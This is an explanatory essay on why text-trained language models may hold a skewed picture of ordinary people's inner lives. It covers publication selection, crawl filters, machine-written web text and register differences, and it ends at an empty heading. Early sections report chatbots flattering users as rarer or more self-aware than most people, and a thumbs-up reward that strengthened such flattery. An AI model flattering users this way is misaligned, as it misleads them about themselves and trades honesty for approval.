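# What public internet text teaches language models about ordinary human inner life

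## How can a model trained on text come to hold a picture of ordinary people?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about people mostly from text, including web pages, forum threads, books, news and academic papers. Someone chose to write each of these texts, and someone chose to make it public. Most of what a person thinks and feels on an ordinary day is never written down. Training therefore provides much more evidence about what people publish than about what they are like the rest of the time.

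In a hypothetical but ordinary exchange, a user tells a chatbot that she often worries her colleagues will find out she is less capable than they think. Many people have this worry and keep it to themselves. The chatbot replies that few people are self-aware enough to notice such a thing. The reply may be kind, but it includes a claim about other people that is probably false.

Replies that compare the user favorably with most people are easy to find. In April 2025 OpenAI briefly released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that they began sharing screenshots. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected several. One user complained about the flattery and was told that the complaint showed "a higher level of self-awareness than most". In a forum post, *ChatGPT says I am rare and nonlinear*,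 another user reports being told that there were perhaps a few hundred people like them among millions, and asks whether this is just how ChatGPT flatters people. Newer models do it too. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a shallow moral argument from a supposed therapist, and the model called it an answer "most people would not arrive at naturally". People share the replies that strike them as absurd or wonderful, so screenshots are poor evidence of how often this happens. But the replies do raise the question of where the comparison with most people comes from.

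### From predicting text to acting as an assistant

A language model starts by learning to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually did. Mathematically, training minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which the model first learns. A model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If 30% of the sentences that open with "Late at night I worry about" go on to money, the ideal prediction gives money a probability of 30%, regardless of how many people actually lie awake worrying about money.

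This first training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled character. Its continuations reflect the kind of author the text suggests, rather than an average of everyone who ever wrote. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) illustrates why with an imaginary encyclopedia whose contributors fall into groups with different beliefs. Each article has one author, who writes what he or she believes, so a model has to infer the sort of author from the opening to predict the rest well. The web is much messier, but each page also comes from a person who was in some state of mind and wanted to achieve something by writing. So a base model can learn a good deal about minds, but it learns about them from writing that people did for a purpose. Its continuation of a confessional blog may also imply a quite different person from its continuation of a professional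 profile.

Resnik (2024) argues more broadly in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that a model that approximates human text this closely will almost certainly capture important parts of the hidden process in people's heads that produced the text, including their prejudices. Word statistics alone give a model no basis for distinguishing what is part of a word's meaning from what merely happens to be true. In his example, working in healthcare is part of the meaning of "nurse", while it just happens to be true at present that nurses often wear blue at work. The same reasoning applies to inner life. A thought may be rare in the corpus because few people have it or because few people publish it, and a model can't tell which from frequency alone.

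Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI wrote after withdrawing its April update to GPT-4o, describes the procedure. OpenAI first fine-tunes the base model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

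That history suggests a rival explanation for the reply to the worried employee. A model might estimate accurately how common her worry is and still have learned from the clicks that people like to hear they are unusual. Both explanations may also contribute. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, many of the Assistant's assumptions about people may come from the corpus, even where its manners come from later training. Anthropic, which develops Claude, is confident that this account captures an important part of how assistants behave, but is less sure how complete it is or whether it will hold as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

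### What counts as a picture of people, and how to test it

A model's picture of people is whatever its predictions and judgements imply about what people typically think, feel and can do. The phrase describes the model's outputs, so a model can have such a picture without consciously believing anything.

The test closest to a model's original training measures its next-word probabilities. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) measured them in 41 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. In each passage an object was moved, and the text left open whether a character would look for it in the old place or the new one. The experimenters varied whether the character knew about the move. The models' probabilities shifted with the character's knowledge, though less than human answers did. Models can evidently learn something about what goes on in other people's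 heads from the statistics of text, though these models did not learn all of it that way.

Researchers can also ask a model directly for an estimate, such as the percentage of people who have a given trait, or have it play many people and compare the results with a real population. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models fill in a depression questionnaire as members of 120 demographic groups. Keough told them to answer according to the statistical likelihood of symptoms in each group, and named federal data sources. The individual patients were convincing, since 97.3% of those with elevated scores satisfied a formal diagnostic rule. But as a population they were far more depressed than American adults, with 18.2% reaching the usual threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% in reality. Yet severe depression, which affects about one adult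 in 170, never appeared in the 14,400 simulations that Keough could compare with national data.

Part of the excess may come from the prompt, which suggests a clinic, where people score higher than people at home. Keough estimates that roughly half of the excess remains when the comparison is with primary-care patients. That half is what we would expect if depressed people write about depression more than other people write about not being depressed. But post-training could also add to the excess, and an experiment on finished assistants can't separate its effect from that of the original training text.

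Finally, researchers can test a model's judgements of users directly by varying what the user contributes and who the user appears to be, then checking whether the model's praise changes accordingly. Vennemeyer and colleagues designed their study this way.

These tests can disagree about the same model. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which examines models as stand-ins for survey respondents, cites earlier findings that the format of a question changes what a model appears to believe, and that simulated samples can match human averages while varying too little. A model that underestimates variation can be right about the typical person and still treat fairly common people as rare. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve, and a model has the average right but only half the true spread. About one person in six is at least one standard deviation above average, but the model would put the figure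 at one in 44.

### From a passing thought to a line in the corpus

Before the worried employee's thought can reach a model, she has to put it into words, which people never do with most of what passes through their heads. She then has to write it down, when she might just tell her partner over dinner. She also has to make the writing public, since developers normally can't access a diary or a private message. Finally, whoever assembles the corpus has to keep the page. Developers use quality filters, which are rules or classifiers for selecting web pages, and these may exclude a rambling late-night post.

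As a formula:

frequency in the corpus ∝ frequency in life × P(put into words) × P(written down) × P(made public) × P(kept)

Each probability is conditional on the thought having passed the step before. If *s* stands for the product of the four, then for any two thoughts X and Y:

corpus(X) / corpus(Y) = [life(X) / life(Y)] × [s(X) / s(Y)]

The corpus distorts the proportions of thoughts found in life when *s* differs from one thought to another, and it surely does. Even if *s* were one in a million, a large enough corpus would preserve those proportions as long as *s* was the same for every thought. Shame and dullness lower *s*, while a good story raises it. The effect of dullness is one source of what researchers call reporting bias, the gap between how often something happens and how often text mentions it.

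An example with invented numbers shows how badly a corpus can misrepresent how common a thought is. Suppose that among a million people, 900,000 have had thought X and 10,000 have had thought Y. If one in 10,000 of the people who had X writes about it in the corpus, and one in 100 of those who had Y does, the corpus contains 90 reports of X and 100 of Y, although X is 90 times as common. When somebody on a page is about to confess to one or the other, a model that predicts this corpus perfectly will put the chance of X at 90 in 190, or about 47%. That estimate is correct for the text, but X makes up about 99% of the thoughts people actually had.

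*The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the historian Ada Palmer first published in The Guardian, raises the same worry without the calculations. It argues that models have minimal access to unscripted conversation, which makes up the vast majority of speech. An online quarrel leaves a permanent written record, but the spoken reconciliation afterwards does not. Film and television dialogue is a poor substitute because writers script it and favour certain situations; police dramas fill a quarter of prime-time programming. The essay also suggests that the confident tone of AI prose will make ordinary self-doubt feel abnormal, which is close to the employee's predicament.

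Their best example is Cicero, who wrote 10% of all surviving Latin and whose works contain 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". He therefore used the word about 21 times as often per page as the rest of surviving Latin does. Without his works, its overall frequency drops to a third of its current level. Anyone who judged Roman preoccupations by counting words would be learning largely about one politician. The formula also simplifies by treating each thought as producing at most one report, when a prolific writer produces thousands and copyists or websites multiply them.

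Schneier and Palmer argue by analogy that training on a narrow slice of writing "may introduce similar distortions". They did not measure any model's view of people.

### Knowing a base rate and using it

The Cicero example also suggests a reply to the worry. Historians know that the surviving Latin is lopsided, and the corrections they publish become text too. Anyone who knows *s* can divide the number of reports by it to recover the true number of people. If *s* is one in 10,000, then 90 reports come from 900,000 people. Corpora contain a good deal of text that helps with this correction. Psychologists publish surveys of feelings that people seldom volunteer, novelists describe thoughts their characters would never say aloud, and diaries sometimes reach print. A model could learn from one well-conducted survey that a worry is common, even if hardly anyone confesses to it in a blog.

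A skewed corpus doesn't guarantee a false picture. But a base rate, meaning how common something is in a given population, is only useful if it affects the answer. A model that gives roughly the right figure when asked for it may not use that figure when a user confides a related worry without mentioning percentages. People also show base-rate neglect, ignoring prior probabilities once they have a vivid description of the case. *CogBias* (2026) traces this idea to 1973 work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and cites a 2024 study that found GPT-4 neglecting base rates about as often as humans.

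A language model can correctly infer what a person knows, yet often fail to use that information when predicting or judging what the person does. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories written with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. GPT-5 correctly answered whether characters like Mary knew about the problem 98.5% of the time. When asked whether the character would pay or report the mould, it was right 64.4% of the time. When asked whether paying was reasonable, it was right only 40.0% of the time, which is worse than chance.

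Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own first answer raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it, but GPT-4o still judged correctly only 42.2% of the time with a reminder. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the same pattern in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. That model recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time, or 63.2% with a reminder. On the OpenToM test, the gap was under nine points for all three models in the paper and vanished for one. How much of its knowledge a model fails to use seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

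Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, come closer to the employee's case because they used actual base rates. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and asked for the probability that each was the doctor, before and after learning that one of them had performed surgery. Both models combined the base rates with the new information almost as Bayes' rule requires. The experimenters then described a person who had reasoned the same way and asked the models to rate that person's competence and morality. The models condemned the person more severely than human participants had.

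The models probably didn't lack the ability, since they had just done the sum themselves. Vitali and Banaji point to a social norm, the wish to appear egalitarian, which takes precedence once the question is about a person. There may also be a norm against telling someone that her private worry is ordinary, since this can sound dismissive. A model could have learned that norm from the corpus or from post-training.

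## Who writes the public text that models learn from, and which of it is kept?

Most people publish very little, let alone about a private worry. Among American adults on TikTok, the most active quarter produced 98% of the public videos, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 2,745 users in August 2023, reported in Axios' *Only half of TikTok users actually post on the platform, report finds* (2024). Six in ten had never posted a public video, and the median user who had posted one had posted six in total, according to The Hill's *One-fourth of TikTok users responsible for nearly all content*.

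On Twitter in 2021, the most active quarter of American adult users wrote about 97% of the tweets, and only 14% of their posts were original tweets, according to Social Media Today. Pew Research Center found that this group posted a median of 65 tweets a month, while the other users posted a median of zero.

This concentration distorts the picture only if the people who write differ from the people who don't. Suppose 40% of the most active quarter of users have some habit of mind, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 17.5% of users have the habit, but they write about 39% of the tweets. If the habit were equally common in both groups, the two figures would match. On TikTok, a Pew passage quoted in Marketing Brew's *A minority of TikTok users are responsible for most of the platform's content* (2024) reports no significant differences by gender, politics or education in who had ever posted.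 That is reassuring about demographics but less so about inner life, since people who post every day are presumably more willing than others to tell strangers what they think.

The other main sources in early corpora also came from narrow groups of writers. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that relatively few people write most of Wikipedia, and that its editors are disproportionately male and urban. The paper also examines OpenWebText, a public copy of the collection that OpenAI built for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In OpenWebText, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest suppliers were news organisations such as the BBC and The Guardian. Reddit's users, whose votes decided what went in, were 71% male in 2016, and 59% were between 18 and 29.

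### Whose websites are in the crawl

The figures for TikTok and Twitter don't apply directly to a pretraining corpus. Developers get most of their text from web crawls, mainly from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has copied public pages since 2008. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that its crawler can't reach pages behind logins, inside apps or on sites that block it, which excludes many of the major social platforms. Most of what remains comes from small sites. The 99% of domains with the fewest important links hold about 70% of the pages with a reasonable amount of text. These domains include the sites of a dog-walking service in Louisville, a German hair salon and an Elks Lodge in Florida.

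*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of who is behind such sites. The researchers searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for English-language websites with a page describing their creator, and paired each of these pages with a random page from the same site, which gave them 10.3 million websites. Some page addresses indicated the kind of creator, since "about-us" suggests an organisation and "about-me" a person. For the rest, they trained a classifier on clues such as pronouns and personal names. Organisations owned 7.7 million of the sites and individuals owned 2.6 million.

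About three-quarters of the sites represent a business, club, school or other organization. A plumber's homepage, for example, has plenty of text but almost nothing about how the plumber feels.

To find out who the individuals were, Lucy and colleagues hand-labelled a thousand sentences and fine-tuned a small language model to distinguish roles that people claimed for themselves, such as designer or mother, from mentions of other people, such as customers. They found at least one role on 77.7% of the individuals' pages, or about two million sites, and those pages averaged 5.5 roles each.

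Jobs in the arts, design, entertainment, sport and media appeared on 1.1 million sites, more than half of the sites with a role. Production was next with 620,000, though that category includes designers and engineers as well as mechanics, followed by community and social service (452,000), computing and mathematics (365,000) and education (308,000). Most of these people have a professional reason to have a website. Photographers need to show their work and therapists need clients to find them, while a warehouse worker gains little from a page about himself.

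### What the older filters removed

Crawled pages include a lot of spam, menus and broken text, so developers have to filter them. Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters that developers had used or described, six meant to measure quality and four to detect English. Five of the quality filters were statistical models that scored a page by its resemblance to a chosen reference collection. The sixth, taken from an early DeepMind model called Gopher, was a set of rules about length, repetition, symbols and common words.

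For the filters that give scores, the experimenters ran two simulations. One kept only the tenth of pages with the highest scores, and the other removed only the tenth with the lowest. A filter that was indifferent to people's roles would therefore keep or remove about 10% of the pages in every role. Actual rates varied widely:

| Filter | Role it kept most | Role it removed most |
|---|---|---|
| Like Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (GPT-3) | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
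| Like pages linked from Reddit (the Pile) | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Like pages that Wikipedia cites (LLaMA) | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
| Like Wikipedia, by classifier | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |
| Like Wikipedia, by predictability (CCNet) | Law clerk, 30% | Jewellery designer, 17% |
| Gopher's rules | Counsellor, 84% | Jewellery designer, 42% |
| English, by fastText | Christian, 32% | Lighting designer, 19% |
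| English, by CLD3 | Counsellor, 30% | Lighting designer, 24% |
| English, by CLD2 | Content strategist, 99% | Laureate, 13% |
| English, by langdetect | Witch, 96% | Production designer, 11% |

Gopher's rules and the last two language detectors pass most pages, so their figures in the middle column would be high for any role. Visual trades did badly partly because their pages contain pictures and product names rather than prose. All five reference-based quality filters also gave lower scores to people in less prestigious occupations, although the relationship was weak. The language detectors penalised Asian sites in particular. CLD2 removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Multilingual pages and unfamiliar names contributed to this gap, as well as differences in topic.

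The filters removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals'. Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse, because organisations can afford editors. Gopher's rules, for instance, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. But with one page per site, that difference would raise individuals' share of pages only from 25.2% to 25.9%.

Filters differed in how they treated personal blogs, where one might hope to find ordinary life. Gopher's rules removed 19% of pages from sites centred on blogging, well below the rate for pages in general, probably because bloggers write long passages in plain sentences. The filter that looked for pages like those Wikipedia cites put 21% of the blog pages in its lowest-scoring tenth. Filters also differed on mothers' pages. The language detector fastText kept the pages of self-described "mummies" at nearly three times the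 average rate, evidently because they were in good English. The Wikipedia classifier removed those of "mommas" and "mamas" at about twice the average rate, evidently because they didn't read much like an encyclopedia.

Gururangan and colleagues had already rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and run it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. With topic and length held equal, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points. People usually describe their own thoughts in the first person, so the filter penalizes the kind of text that contains most of the direct evidence about those thoughts.

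The filter also favoured larger schools in richer, more urban and more educated areas, but each effect was modest. Doubling local house prices, or raising the share of adults with a degree by 17 percentage points, added about one point to a newspaper's average score. All the school and neighbourhood measures together explained 14% of the variation between schools. The scores did not track other notions of quality either. Factually unreliable news outlets scored as high as reliable ones. In English exam essays, scores varied far more with the question than with the examiner's mark. Essays on whether advertisements oversell products scored nearly 70 points higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, a question that tended to draw out personal experiences. Vocabulary could also explain this gap, since the web is full of text about products.

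How much filtering changes the proportions of thoughts in a corpus depends on how strict the filter is. If it removes 20% of one group's pages and 10% of everyone else's, the group's share falls by about a ninth relative to everyone else's. That is tiny compared with differences in people's willingness to publish, which can easily reach a factor of a hundred. But when a filter keeps only a tenth of all pages, a favoured group can reach more than four times its original share, as game developers did in the table.

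### How developers choose pages now

More recent filters use language models to judge text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) compares two that developers of open corpora have used. The first, FineWeb-Edu, is a small model that imitates a larger model's ratings of how educational a page is. The other, from the DCLM project, selects text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. In the experiment, each kept 29 billion of 200 billion tokens, or about 15%.

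Wettig and colleagues sorted the pages by 24 topics and 24 formats to see how filtering had changed the mix. Both filters increased the share of politics, health, science and history, and of reference articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. They differed on less instructive material, with DCLM's filter keeping far more entertainment, games, comment sections and creative writing than the other did. A developer's choice between these two popular filters can therefore affect whether a given comment thread reaches a model.

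Developers choose filters largely by how well the resulting models do on tests. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised a one-billion-parameter model's average score on nine question-answering tests from 51.6% to 54.2%. Wettig and colleagues then copied its mix of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each category, and still got 84% of the gain. Much of what the filter selects as quality is therefore a matter of topic and format. But the filtered model was worse at predicting what people write on the web. Its perplexity on held-out text, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, was 14.7, compared with 12.1 without the filter.

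An educational filter could still improve a model's picture of people in some respects. It would presumably discard a rambling confession of self-doubt and keep a health article that gives the proportion of people who have such doubts. The article is more useful for estimating how common the doubts are, but may be less useful for learning how they feel or what sets them off. Wettig and colleagues didn't test either kind of learning, and neither Lucy and colleagues nor Gururangan and colleagues trained models on the pages that survived filtering, so their evidence shows whose pages remain but not what models learn from them.

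Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current training corpus in unusual detail. Beam, an open-weight model, was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. English web pages supplied 35% of them, web pages in other languages 5%, code 35% and scientific and technical material 24%. On average, training passed over the code more than twice and the English web pages about one and a half times. Code rarely mentions private thoughts, so its large share doesn't by itself change how common one thought appears relative to another. That depends on which web pages are selected.

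For that selection Reflection AI started with 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and from commercial crawls. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion. Classifiers separated out mathematics, code and science, and the developers then looked for suitable filters for each domain. They had judge models score samples of pages from 0 to 4 and measured each candidate filter by

efficiency = rise in the average judge score / share of tokens removed

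By this measure, a good filter raises the score a lot while discarding little text. The developers had a practical reason to abandon the older rules, which would have discarded 80–88% of their technical web text. They ran that check on mathematics, code and science, which matter most for a model built for coding and reasoning.

Even this report doesn't name the judge models or the companies that supplied crawls. Its breakdown of the corpus puts the whole English web in one category, so readers can't tell how much of it is forums, diaries or shop pages. Lucy and colleagues complained in 2024 that some descriptions of filters were too vague to reproduce, and that the most prominent commercial models often lacked the documentation needed to study their filters at all. Without that documentation, people outside the company can't tell whose pages were kept.

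### Pages that people did not write

Until 2022, one could assume that a person had written nearly every page of prose. In the best recent measurement of how far that has changed, Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites, compared with about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

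Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found a much lower share, with signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. Both teams used the same open detector from the company Pangram, but in different ways. According to the report's methodology page, Pew Research Center set its threshold to match Pangram's commercial detector and then simply counted the pages above it. Visokay and colleagues appear to have used a looser setting, since their detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, against about 1% in Pew's early samples. Visokay's team treated those early flags as false alarms and corrected for them, and used texts of known origin to estimate how much the detector missed. They also left out pages with very little text.

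The correction makes their estimate the better one, though it still depends heavily on a single detector. The second detector they used did hardly better than chance on real web pages. For English, a cautious reader might take Pew's figure of a tenth as a low estimate and a third as a plausible one.

Machine text is more common on new pages than on the web as a whole, because much of the web is old. Pew found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10–15% of all pages carry a date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also puts the share at about 35% for websites new in mid-2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search-marketing firm Graphite, gives about 50% for new articles, with little change since early 2025. Graphite counts an article as AI-generated when a detector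 attributes most of its text to AI writing or assistance. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) cautions that many articles now mix human and AI work, since a person may use AI to outline, draft or edit.

That mixture affects what a page can reveal about people. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an account of her divorce has still reported something that happened to her. A page about divorced people's feelings that a model wrote from scratch restates the model's picture of people rather than anyone's experience, and the next model may learn from it as though it were new evidence.

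If *m* is the share of machine-written text, then for any thought X:

frequency in the corpus = (1 − *m*) × frequency in human text + *m* × frequency in machine text

Models don't reproduce the proportions of human text exactly, so machine-written pages change the proportions in the corpus. Even if they didn't, they would make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about the effects of AI text and found support for two: the web's range of meaning is narrowing and its tone is becoming more positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of human-written pages on some subject admit to self-doubt and 5% of machine-written pages do. If one-third of the pages are machine-written (*m* = 1/3), the figure for the whole corpus falls to 15%, even though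 people are as doubtful as before.

The growth in machine text is also concentrated on ordinary people's sites. The least-linked sites, which include small businesses, local groups and personal pages, had the highest share of machine text at 27.5%, compared with 11.6% for the most central sites. How much of it ends up in a given corpus depends on the developer, who can use older snapshots or try to filter it out. But a filter that selects for resemblance to GPT-4 conversations might favour machine text.

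Machine text also makes errors harder to trace to their cause. Much of it comes from assistants, whose tone developers have shaped through post-training. A base model that learns from this text can pick up an earlier assistant's cheerfulness or flattery without any post-training of its own. Experimenters who want to isolate the effect of human writing would need a base model trained only on text from before 2022, or one whose developers can say how much machine text its training data contains.

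## How does public writing differ from everyday talk and private writing?

Over dinner, the worried employee might tell her partner, "I dunno, I just think they'll work it out eventually, you know?" In an article for a careers website, she might write that persistent doubts about professional competence are common among employees in demanding roles. Both sentences come from the same worry, but they use very different grammar. Linguists call a variety of language tied to a situation a register. Conversation, news and academic writing are examples. Pretraining corpora contain far more of some registers than of others, and private conversation is among the scarcest.

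### Scoring a text by its grammar

In 1988, the American linguist Douglas Biber published what became the standard method for comparing registers. According to *Dimensions of English*, a set of teaching pages from the University of Bamberg, he used 87 transcripts of speech and about 500 written texts from 15 genres. He added personal and professional letters, which neither collection covered.

He first counted 67 linguistic features in every text, among them contractions, passives and past-tense verbs, and adjusted the counts for length. He then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of features that rise and fall together from one text to the next. Texts full of contractions, for instance, also tend to have a lot of "I" and "you" and relatively few nouns. Each feature has a loading, a number that shows how closely it follows the group and in which direction. Biber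 then worked out what purpose the features in a group might share, and treated the group as a dimension on which he could place any text:

score = sum of *z* for features with positive loadings − sum of *z* for features with negative loadings

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which a feature's rate in the text exceeds the average for all the texts.

The most powerful dimension runs from "involved" language, which people use to interact and express feelings, to "informational" language. Its strongest positive features are private verbs such as "think" and "feel" (0.96), omission of "that" (0.91) and contractions (0.90). Nouns (−0.80), long words (−0.58) and prepositions (−0.54) lower the score. The employee's remark to her partner contains all three positive features, while the sentence from her article contains none.

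Telephone and face-to-face conversations score about 35 on this dimension, and personal letters just under 20. General fiction scores near zero, and academic prose and press reports about −15. A personal letter is therefore closer to a conversation than to an academic article. Broadcasts are spoken but score slightly below zero. The intended audience seems to matter at least as much as whether people speak or write.

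Another dimension measures how much a text depends on its audience knowing the situation. Personal letters and face-to-face conversations, where friends can mention someone without explaining who that person is, both score around −4, while academic prose scores above 4.

Private verbs, which name mental states, are the most interesting feature for a model's picture of inner life. People use them most in the kinds of speech and writing that seldom reach the web. But "I think" often just softens a claim, so counting these verbs is a poor way to measure how much thinking a text describes.

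### How much of the web resembles conversation?

In *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, Biber, Egbert and Davies studied what kinds of writing the web contains. They drew a random sample of 48,571 English pages that Google had returned for common phrases in late 2012 and paid 908 people to classify them, with four people judging each page. Narratives made up 31.2% of the sample, and more than two-thirds of these were news or sports reports. Informational pages made up 14.5%, opinion 11.2%, and forums and other discussions 6.4%. Another 29.2% mixed several purposes.

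Only 0.7% of the sampled pages began as speech, and three-quarters of those were interviews. Personal blogs about the writer's own experiences made up 3.5%, which Biber and colleagues considered remarkably high for the public web. They would expect more writing of this kind in private social media and on pages with fewer than 75 words, both of which the sample excluded. People who think of the internet as chatty may have tweets, blogs and emails in mind. Biber and Egbert point out in *Register Variation on the Searchable Web* (2021) that most linguists had also concentrated on these.

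Away from the web, most language is spoken, and hardly anyone writes any of it down. Matthias Mehl and his colleagues estimated in 2007, from recorders worn by university students, that people speak about 16,000 words a day. That is more than 100,000 words a week, about the length of a novel.

Everyday talk is expensive to transcribe. *The Spoken BNC2014* (Love, Dembry and colleagues, 2017) describes the first public collection of everyday British conversation since 1994. Volunteers recorded themselves and the people around them on smartphones between 2012 and 2016. The corpus has 11.5 million words from 668 speakers, or about 17,000 words each, which is roughly one day's talk by Mehl's estimate. Love and colleagues cite a rough guess from 2002 that collecting a million words of natural speech costs at least ten times as much as collecting the same amount of newspaper text, and they think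 the gap has since widened. The entire Spoken BNC2014 would make up less than a millionth of the corpus that Reflection AI used to train Beam.

### What editing removes

Love and colleagues quote a few lines from the older British corpus. One person asks, "Why not just put a video on?" Another asks whether somebody saw a particular game show. A third begins a sentence about what will happen if John Major wins the election, but the transcriber can't make out the end. A lot of conversation consists of remarks like these, which nobody would publish and which mean little to anyone who wasn't in the room.

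People compose speech as they go, so they hesitate, start again and correct themselves in front of the listener. Writers do much the same, but they can remove the signs of it. Speakers can also be vague, since the listener can ask what they mean. Consistent with this, Biber's loadings associate "it", hedges such as "something like", indefinite pronouns such as "something", and "do" in place of a more exact verb with involved language.

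Editing also tends to remove half-formed opinions. In *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, Schneier and Palmer observe that students often turn to AI because they have trouble expressing what they think. They argue that people often discover what they think by saying or writing it, and that it is normal and healthy to make uncertain statements. They base this on their experience as teachers rather than on measurements. Readers of a published essay see the writer's final opinion and rarely the earlier ones.

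Private and unpublished writing keeps more features of everyday talk. Personal letters score much closer to conversation than most published prose does. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) compared statistics reports that students wrote before language models were available with writing by experts and by models. Even in these reports, the students used relatively many first-person pronouns, contractions and words such as "well" and "anyway".

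Emails, text messages and diaries are harder to study because researchers can usually get them only through consent or accident. The best-known public collection of workplace email exists because American regulators released the mailboxes of employees at Enron, an energy company, while investigating it. People who volunteer their messages can leave out the embarrassing ones, so private collections have a selection problem too.

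### How models write compared with people

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with assistants and found that writing like a report is mainly a habit of assistants. If models learn mostly from edited prose, one might have expected it of all of them. The researchers collected 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, blogs, podcast transcripts and film scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first passage to continue in the same style, then compared Biber's features in each continuation with those in the second human passage.

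GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate. It used the word "tapestry" in 23% of its texts, and 155 times as often as people did. The assistant versions of Llama 3 showed some of the same patterns, but the base versions stayed near human rates on most features. A simple classifier could still distinguish the base models' writing from human text about 75% of the time.

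Reinhart and colleagues conclude that the selection of training texts can't fully explain why chatbots write stiffly, and that post-training has a central role. A chatbot's stiff prose is therefore weak evidence about its pretraining corpus.

A separate team of linguists reached a similar result. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) measured how far a model's continuation departs from human text, relative to how much two consecutive human passages differ. Their *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that base models generally did better than assistants, and that models imitated storytelling more easily than language that relies on a shared situation, as conversation and personal letters typically do.

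*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compares two generations of models with New York Times articles from two different years. The newer models, which had been post-trained, varied less in grammar and especially in vocabulary than the older ones, which had not. The newspaper's English barely changed between those years. This fits the same explanation, though the two generations presumably differed in other ways too.

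This evidence doesn't settle how well base models have learned private conversation. The speech in Reinhart and colleagues' experiment came from sources such as podcasts, and the models were given 500 words of it to continue. A model can continue the style of its prompt even if that style has little influence on how the model represents people in general.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, tested everyday talk by giving seven open-weight assistants details of the speakers, topics and setting from the Spoken BNC2014 and asking for a conversation to match. All seven produced conversations that were less involved than the real ones. The researchers also measured the overall distance between model and human text on all 67 features, using the distance between two human samples as a baseline. Relative to that baseline, the models were much further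 from human text in conversation than in how-to articles, and showing them up to three real examples generally helped only a little. The study left out base models because these tend not to follow instructions, so its results can't show whether the training corpus had too little conversation or post-training had suppressed what the models learned from it.

### Whose style is it?

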